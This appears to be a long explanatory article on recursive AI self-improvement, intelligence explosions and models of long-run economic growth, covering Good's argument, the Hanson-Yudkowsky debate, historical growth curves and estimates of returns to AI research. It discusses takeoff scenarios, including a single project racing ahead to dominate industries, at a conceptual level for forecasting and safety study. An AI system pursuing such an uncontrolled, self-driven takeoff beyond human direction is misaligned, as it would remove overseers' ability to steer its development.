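# Recursive self-improvement of AI and the phases of economic growth during and after an intelligence explosion

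## What are recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The term covers partial as well as full automation, so people may still choose the goals, check the results and pay for the computers. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI does the research. Like AI researchers, economists study these ideas, because strong enough self-improvement might eventually speed up economic growth.

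The loop is easiest to see inside an AI company. Each time Anthropic releases a new version of its model Claude, staff give it code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark call this test a miniature of the experimental loop in research. Claude also writes most of the code that goes into the company's own codebase and runs many of its experiments, so earlier versions of Claude do part of the work of building each new one. Humans still largely decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

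### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded directly from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

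Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument implicitly assumes the process repeats, with each machine building the next. But repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Good offered no reason to think that the next improvement comes as easily as the last. A better designer may face a harder problem, because earlier designers have already used up the easy ideas.

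Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each new machine does design work twice as fast as its maker. If every improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven, so progress speeds up. If every improvement needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though each machine is a better designer than its maker, as Good supposed.

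In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against Good by name. They argue that even full automation of AI research may not produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some other necessary input limits the loop. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

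In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the plausibility of an intelligence explosion as a question about investment, asking how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. The pessimistic case starts from the observation that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If returns follow the natural logarithm, an AI that puts 1,000 units of effort into improving itself gains 6.908 units. If it adds those to its stock and tries again, it gains only 6.915, which is hardly worth the effort.

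The optimistic case relies on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that returns to better brain design need not collapse. Humans also could never use the gains from farming or science to make their neurons faster, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and software. Yudkowsky favours this side but calls the evolutionary comparison heavily oversimplified. The comparison is also weak evidence because natural selection and an AI laboratory search in very different ways. The pessimistic argument is weak for a similar reason, since a general rule about search problems is little guide to the particular problems that AI researchers face.

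### One term, several meanings

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in writings from 2001 and 2008 and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, plausibly coined it. Writers now use it for at least three different claims, which explains much of the disagreement about whether it "has begun".

In its widest usage, "recursive self-improvement" covers almost any AI contribution to AI research. Ord includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work or where the gains quickly fade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) applied the term to a statement from Anthropic that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research and development. Anthropic, in its own essay, uses the term only for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor on its own, and says it has not reached that point.

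Cunningham and colleagues prefer to set the phrase aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computer chips, stop growing. This is a separate question from whether research is automated, since progress at a laboratory with no human researchers could still slow if each discovery made the next one much harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the start of self-amplification at the point where added research ability outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress, whatever the system's level of intelligence.

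The word "self" is also misleading, because the loop can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program editing its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI research produces the AI that does the research. Improvement is recursive when the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's older classification, which *ReSI* (2026) adopts, uses this criterion to distinguish recursive self-improvement, where each version is better at improving later versions, from mere self-modification and from self-improvement within a fixed algorithm.

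A small experiment shows how hard that last condition is to establish. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system called AIDE², in which one AI agent rewrites the code of another. The language models stayed fixed, and the system could change only the code around them, such as the rules for which idea to try next and what to remember. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and graded each working version on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. It kept a rewrite only if it beat the best version so far on hidden data, and seven did. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that their company's engineers had developed over two years.

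However, that human-engineered agent proposed all the rewrites throughout the run. The run produced better research agents but didn't test whether a better agent finds the *next* improvement faster. The team later had one of the new agents propose the rewrites instead. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy, and repeat runs too expensive, to show whether it did the job better than the human-engineered agent. The experiment therefore demonstrates a working loop but doesn't settle Good's missing step.

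Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for cases where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The wider sense, a period of much faster progress with AI doing the research, is more useful for asking what might happen. The most discussed kind is the software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data drive all the progress while the stock of chips stays the same.

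### Growth rates and four curves

The growth rate of a quantity is its percentage increase over some period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. At low, steady rates, the doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs unchanged. If 1% more research effort yields 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it stays at 0.5, a laboratory must quadruple its effort to double its discoveries. A self-improvement loop is a chain of such responses, in which better algorithms lead to more capable models, which lead to still better algorithms. The combined strength of these responses determines whether progress speeds up.

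Four curves come up repeatedly in this field:

- **Exponential** growth has a constant percentage rate.
- **Super-exponential** growth has a percentage rate that itself keeps rising.
- **Singular** growth is the kind of super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model.
- **Logistic** growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, tracing an S.

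The table starts each curve at 100.

| Curve | Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | add 20% every year | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| Super-exponential | add 10%, then 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 |
| Singular | 400 ÷ (4 − years passed) | 133 | 200 | 400 | infinite | no value |
| Logistic, ceiling 900 | the ratio of the level to the room left below the ceiling doubles every year | 180 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 720 |

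The logistic row starts at 100, which is 800 below the ceiling, a ratio of one to eight. A year later it is at 180, which is 720 below the ceiling, a ratio of one to four. This curve is ahead of all the others for three years even though it is the only one with a ceiling, so early speed is weak evidence of which curve a process is on.

The singular row follows a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Ord recounts. In it, AI does all the research needed to keep doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is only that growth might follow such a curve closely for a while, perhaps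 across a large range of capability, before something stops it.

Rising growth rates don't by themselves point to a singularity. The pattern in the second row, which extends Ord's example, could continue forever without reaching infinity. Whether a singularity occurs depends partly on the generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes. If a turn can never take less than some minimum, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

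These curves are also hard to apply to AI because there is no agreed unit of progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, derived from the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs improved exponentially. The claim that AI progress is exponential therefore means little without a stated unit.

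### AI progress, economic growth and the level of output

AI progress could speed up without faster economic growth, and growth could speed up without faster AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can check, while most economically valuable abilities lag behind. Anthropic likewise expects that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production or markets, since even a more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to observe the effects of taking a drug for that long.

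In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the reverse case, an economy that could turn computers directly into skilled workers by running copies of human minds. The modelled economy doubled in size within months. Yudkowsky notes that nothing in the model is smarter than a human or designs anything smarter than itself.

AI could also raise the level of output permanently without permanently raising the growth rate. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year, and over one decade AI makes its output twice what it would otherwise have been. Output grows about 9% a year during that decade. Growth then returns to 2%, but people stay twice as rich as they would have been. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 4% would take about 36 years to open the same gap, but the gap would then keep widening.

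Stabilisation, the end of rising growth rates, can mean either that growth settles at a steady new rate or that output levels off. An economy that settled at 20% growth a year would increase its output about sixfold every decade, while one that reached a plateau would stop growing, perhaps at a very high level. In Ord's account of AI capability, different limits lead to these outcomes. A minimum time per generation, with each generation adding the same percentage, keeps capability growing exponentially at a fast but constant rate. A ceiling on capability eventually stops its growth.

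### A local takeoff or an economy-wide one

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and emerges able to dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext while pursuing this plan of using tools to improve tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced no competitors. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so gains spread and the whole economy advances together. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because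 what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. In Yudkowsky's view, a self-improving AI resembles the arrival of human brains more than a software team, and a sudden, local takeoff is a real possibility. Engelbart is only one case, and his tools did none of the thinking, so his example is weaker evidence against a takeoff by an AI that does its own research. Hanson also argued from history that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

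## Has economic growth changed phase before?

Hanson claims, based on a model of the past two million years, that only a few bursts of improvement have changed the world economy's growth rate. In a rival reading, the same history is a single curve that has kept getting steeper, with no separate phases. The two readings give different forecasts, and both rely on guesses about how many people lived in the distant past.

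### Three phases, each far faster than the last

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for a few exponential curves that could reproduce estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce in a year. His preferred version uses only three curves.

| Phase | Doubling time of world product | When it begins to dominate | Doublings of world product it adds |
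|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's model gives a surprisingly late date of 2020 for industry because it lets phases overlap and fits the data best if farming gave way to industry slowly. In 2000, world output was doubling about every 15 years, and on this view growth was still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. A simpler version of the model adds up four separate curves. Its industrial curve doubles every 15 years, but this version needs an extra phase from 1730, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret.

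Hanson pictures a new sector growing quickly inside an old, slow-growing economy. At first the new sector is too small to affect the total. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it eventually makes up most of the economy, which then grows at that rate too. This rarely happens, because most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. A new phase might also need an economy of some minimum size or density, which would explain why it didn't start earlier.

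Hanson forecast the next phase by assuming that it would speed up growth about as much as earlier phases had. He added an older comparison, between foraging and the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. That gave him three jumps, each of which cut the doubling time by a factor of about 140 to 250. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

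The three results agree closely, but only two of them compare one economy with another, because the third uses brain size. The four-curve version gives a range of two and a half weeks to four years. The start date of the next phase is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next phase would have begun in 1976 or 1996, while another way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) concluded only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster phase within the next century.

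### One curve that keeps getting steeper

The other reading starts from a feedback loop between population and ideas. For most of history, better tools and crops made the population larger but not lastingly richer, because it grew until most families were again close to subsistence. A larger population came up with more ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so each useful one raised output widely, which fed still more people. Twice as many people with twice as many fields and ploughs can grow about twice as much food, and the ideas they add push output above double. Growth therefore speeds up as the population gets larger.

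In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned this loop into an equation and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar equation to world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B*

Here *s* is a constant and *B* is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 for population, and Roodman estimated it at 0.55 for output. Roodman's estimate means that each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by 46% and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. As in Solomonoff's thought experiment, infinitely many of these ever-faster doublings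 fit into a finite time.

Real history also contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the equation and simulated thousands of alternative histories. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his less technical account for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes one run in which growth explodes by 3000 BC and others in which it still hasn't by AD 5000. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in simulations that start from actual output in 2019, an explosion is all but certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side.

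Roodman takes the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might shoot upwards or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics.

His model also fits the past 200 years badly. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories he simulated from 1700 onwards, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The industrial revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than a fluctuation around a smooth curve, which favours Hanson. Recent growth counts against both readings. It has been slower than the model predicts since 1990, and world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, with no sign of a move towards Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years.

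### The singularity of Friday 13 November 2026

One prediction from this family of curves had a date close enough to test. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) argued that humans might be an exception to the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth because members compete for food and space. Because humans communicate and cooperate, a larger population could be better at protecting and feeding itself, so each person's contribution to growth could rise with population size.

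They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. When *t* reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the population is infinite. The decimal corresponds to the middle of November, which allowed the authors to choose Friday the 13th. Because the power is so close to one, halving the time left doubles the population. In 1827, with 200 years to go, the next doubling would take about 100 years. In 1927 it would take about 50.

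| Year | Years left | Population in the formula | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,027 | 187 million | 0.1% |
| 1800 | 227 | 833 million | 0.4% |
| 1900 | 127 | 1.5 billion | 0.8% |
| 1958 | 69 | 2.7 billion | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% |
| Start of 2026 | 0.87 | 205 billion | 114% |

The curve fit well, with the estimates typically differing from it by about 7%, and the authors gave the date a margin of error of only five and a half years. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence available in his day. They also agreed with those who thought that farming technology would keep up with population, so they wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

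World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 by the late 2010s. The world had about 8.3 billion people in 2026, according to Selecciones (2026), and the United Nations projects current growth at a little over 0.8% a year.

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. One leading explanation, which Roodman builds into his equations, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Higher output no longer produced a larger population, which broke the loop. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed that governments halve the birth rate, perhaps by taxing large families. As IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) points out, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

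The failure also shows that a forecast with a narrow margin of error can still be unreliable. The five and a half years measured how tightly past estimates clustered around the curve, but didn't include the chance that the curve would stop applying. The same is true of Roodman's 16 years and of the range in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000), which puts the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years.

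### Steady growth despite more and more research

Income per person in the United States has grown 1.7% a year on average since 1820. For much of that time the country has been near the economic frontier, where an economy has to find new methods because it can copy few from richer countries. Over the past century, frontier growth has stayed near 2% a year, even though research effort has grown enormously.

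More research has not brought proportionally faster progress, or growth would have accelerated. The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, gives some examples. In the 1860s doctors could cut deaths from infection by washing their hands and sterilising their instruments, whereas researchers now sequence genomes and print mRNA. Galileo needed only a telescope, while astronomers have since built LIGO, a huge detector of gravitational waves. Much of the extra research effort therefore only keeps progress at its old pace.

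Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate for the US economy in which 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Under this estimate, doubling research effort produces a one-time productivity gain of about 25%. Productivity can grow about 1.3% a year while effort grows 4% a year, but productivity growth fades if effort levels off.

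Ideas becoming harder to find would not have been enough to stop the old acceleration, though. Suppose that doubling the number of people and machines doubles output, and that the extra research adds another 25%. Output is then two and a half times as high. If the population grew in proportion to output, as it once did, output would rise by an even larger factor in the next round. Besiroglu explains in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that the demographic transition broke this link between output and population, so economic growth came to depend on how fast the population grew. AI workers could restore the link, since an economy can use its output to build more of them.

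This account explains the long acceleration and its end, but it explains the steady growth since then less well. Erdil and Besiroglu treat long-run output growth of around 3% a year as matching population growth, but the match is loose. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a similar fall in the growth of income per person. A rising share of workers in research could have offset the decline, but that share can't rise forever. Roodman argues that standard theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the steady modern rate could be a temporary departure from a longer trend.

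Some economists doubt that productivity grows by a steady percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that it rises by roughly the same amount each year. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows 2% at first but only 1% a year once it reaches 200. In an earlier paper, *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This gives a third reading of history, in which productivity rises in a straight line that occasionally becomes steeper.

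### How much can anyone know about ancient growth?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the most thorough critique of the accelerating curve. It traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas many researchers use, wrote of their early estimates, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of ancient output add little independent evidence, because the economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, calculated them largely from the population figures.

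Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but argues that a single transition explains this at least as well as a curve going back to the start of farming. When he fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, the range for *B* was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, likewise finds that population grew exponentially at first and began to follow a hyperbola like von Foerster's only around 1700.

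The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the accelerating curve in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He argued that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano conceded that the argument depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population merely doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it only about 100 times over the earlier period, which is plausible. An error of 50% in that estimate could therefore remove much of the evidence for acceleration before modern times.

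Christiano still preferred the single curve. He argued that a three-phase model has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, yet it fits the more reliable data since 1500 poorly. Garfinkel replied that a transition needn't look like two neat exponentials. For example, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas was an unusual event that may have caused much of the population growth after 1500. He also thought the three kinds of economy differ too deeply for one equation to cover them. Foragers on the move couldn't accumulate much equipment, and farming societies had to get nearly all their energy from plants and animals.

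Roodman replied that the important question is instead whether *B* is above zero, since any positive value leads to a singularity if the trend continues. He saw no special importance in a value of exactly one, which makes growth proportional to size. He agreed that acceleration may come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he noted that Hanson's phases, if extended forward, also shorten until they amount to a singularity.

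Garfinkel has the better case on the data. The ancient figures can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps, and the predicted date of a singularity shifts by centuries depending on the period chosen. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth between AD 1 and 500 points to a singularity between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 points to about 2100. The small number of past transitions is a separate problem for Hanson that better archaeology can't solve.

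A more modest conclusion depends less on this dispute. Tom Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that because growth has sped up greatly over history, even people who trust none of these models should give some probability to its doing so again. That is a reason not to dismiss faster growth, but it is almost no help in predicting when faster growth would come or how fast it would be.

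### How fast growth has ended

In Hanson's account, the foraging and farming economies kept growing at their old pace while a faster-growing economy overtook them. Countries that grow quickly by catching up with the frontier do slow down, as Japan did, because they have fewer methods left to copy. World population stopped accelerating when richer families chose to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop between rising incomes and population growth long before the world ran out of food or space. World output still went on doubling about every two decades.

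The change was also hard to see in the total population. In 1968 the population was growing by 2.1% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7% for that year, so it stayed close to the curve long after its growth had begun to slow. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still above the curve in 1994, while IBTimes UK puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. Anyone comparing only the total with the curve would have noticed the end of the acceleration about 25 years late.

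## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

World population stopped accelerating because one link in its feedback loop weakened. A loop in which AI does AI research could also weaken, since each discovery may make the next one harder. Most studies of this question start from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones, which can explain why economic growth stays steady even as the amount of research keeps increasing.

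### The idea-production equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

progress in software = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The loop's behaviour depends on the other two numbers, λ and β.

λ measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so economists usually assume that λ is below 1. If it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

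β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from the training data they gather from the web, and they have corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either gain a second time. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples.

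With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth fade. The returns to research, *r*, describe how quickly research effort must rise to keep growth steady. An *r* of 2 means that each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles twice. In the equation, *r* equals λ/β. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this ratio from a 2020 study of research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. During steady growth, as Cunningham and colleagues show, *r* also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past data, before any AI does the research.

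### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips, *C*, stays fixed. The amount of labour is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this in place of *L* gives

progress in software = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Better software now adds λ to the exponent by supplying more researchers and subtracts β by using up the easy ideas. If λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to *r* being above 1, the exponent is above 1, so a 1% rise in efficiency raises progress by more than 1% and growth speeds up. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth fades.

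Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, which can be confused with the returns to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's *r* is 1.2, while the returns to research are 1.5. Both cross 1 at the same point, but they otherwise differ.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

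| λ − β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | about 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | about 242 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the first row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many would take about 93 months in total. In the last row, efficiency rises forever, but more and more slowly.

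*r* shows whether the loop speeds up or fades, but not how fast. *GATE* (2025), a model of the effects of AI automation, uses an *r* of 1.25 for software, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. Because λ exceeds β by only 0.08, ten doublings would take about 95 months. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, *r* would still be 1.25, but ten doublings would take 70 months. This matters because, according to *GATE*, researchers can usually estimate the ratio more reliably than λ and β separately.

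A loop that fades can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that AI software has a doubling time of one month when full automation begins. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, the doubling time shrinks to 19 days, then 12, then under eight, then under five. Both examples assume λ is 1, meaning that AI researchers never duplicate work. With a lower λ, both paths would be closer to steady growth.

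The same equation gives a very different result for technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, which puts *r* at about 0.3. With those numbers and a fixed stock of chips, the second doubling would take about three times as long as the first. The case for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI software being much easier to improve than most technology.

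### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Eth and Davidson looked for evidence that *r* is above 1. Their main example is image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the growth in research effort, which it measured by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

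Eth and Davidson collected central estimates for other kinds of software too:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

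The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing 28%, the typical yearly improvement in algorithms that handle large amounts of data, by about 7%, the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The chess, linear programming and logic programs also work differently from modern AI.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after training, such as giving a model better tools, and including these might double *r*. They also leave out many new abilities, which might double it again. These adjustments gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments, whereas a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without one, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between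 30% and 60% if full automation arrived, the stock of chips then stayed fixed, and people didn't act to prevent it.

That is a reasonable reading of weak evidence, but the conclusion depends heavily on the adjustments. Each is a rough guess, and each is large enough to change whether the loop speeds up or fades.

Most of the data also measure how much compute it takes to train an AI system, whereas the equation uses the compute needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers fit on a fixed stock of chips. A model half the size takes half as much compute to run. It also needs only about half as much training data, so training it takes about a quarter as much compute. If all progress took this form, running efficiency would improve at half the rate of training efficiency, and the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would fall to 0.7. Eth and Davidson think the real gap is much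 smaller. For image recognition, OpenAI found that the two kinds of efficiency doubled at almost the same pace, every 15 and 16 months. Developers can also use gains in training efficiency to build larger and more capable models.

Several of these estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Their best data are for chess, where they estimate an *r* of 0.825. Even there, they found only weak evidence that research effort drove the improvement, because they couldn't correct for other influences on both effort and improvement. They also warn that where the data amount to a single average rate of progress, the calculated ranges understate the real uncertainty.

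### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho returned to the question in 2025 with Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed the loop. In the first row of the earlier table, a tenfold speedup takes almost seven years, so this result requires a faster start, a wider gap between λ and β, or both.

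Ho and Whitfill put much less weight on their own numbers. They had measured research effort by counting papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections" (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which owe much to computer vision research. Counting all computer vision papers would also be wrong, since most have nothing to do with language.

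They also measured research effort using OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers. From late 2022, the spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. Weighting compute twice as heavily as staff, to match its share of research spending, gives an *r* just under 1. But this measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. That research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*. A reasonable change in how researchers count effort is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

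The figures for progress are no better, because researchers have only an average rate of improvement for language models and have to assume that it was constant. Models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress.

Ho and Whitfill's second objection is to the equation itself. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few per cent a year. After full automation, research labour might grow a thousandfold within a few years, far outside the range in which the equation has been tested. The equation also puts no limit on parallel work, so it implies that enough researchers could improve software almost without limit in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Some of the fitted values of λ are also implausible because they are above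 1, which would mean that adding researchers makes each one *more* productive. And if progress needs chips for experiments as well as labour, a simple correction cuts all the estimates of *r* by about two thirds, to below 1.

They concluded that researchers would learn more from experiments than from analysing the same records further. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. The most important experiments would be expensive because they need as much computing power as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

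The objections are strong, but they don't show that *r* is below 1, because some of the errors probably make the estimates too high and others too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reached a similar view of the earlier data, calling an accelerating software loop plausible but unproven. The historical estimates suggest that *r* for AI software is near 1. That is high compared with most technology, but it leaves open whether a fully automated loop would speed up.

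### Acceleration without a singularity

In Jones's equation with AI labour, any *r* above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord shows this follows from assuming that progress always depends on a fixed power of *A*. Other equations also give growth that speeds up forever but never reaches infinity.

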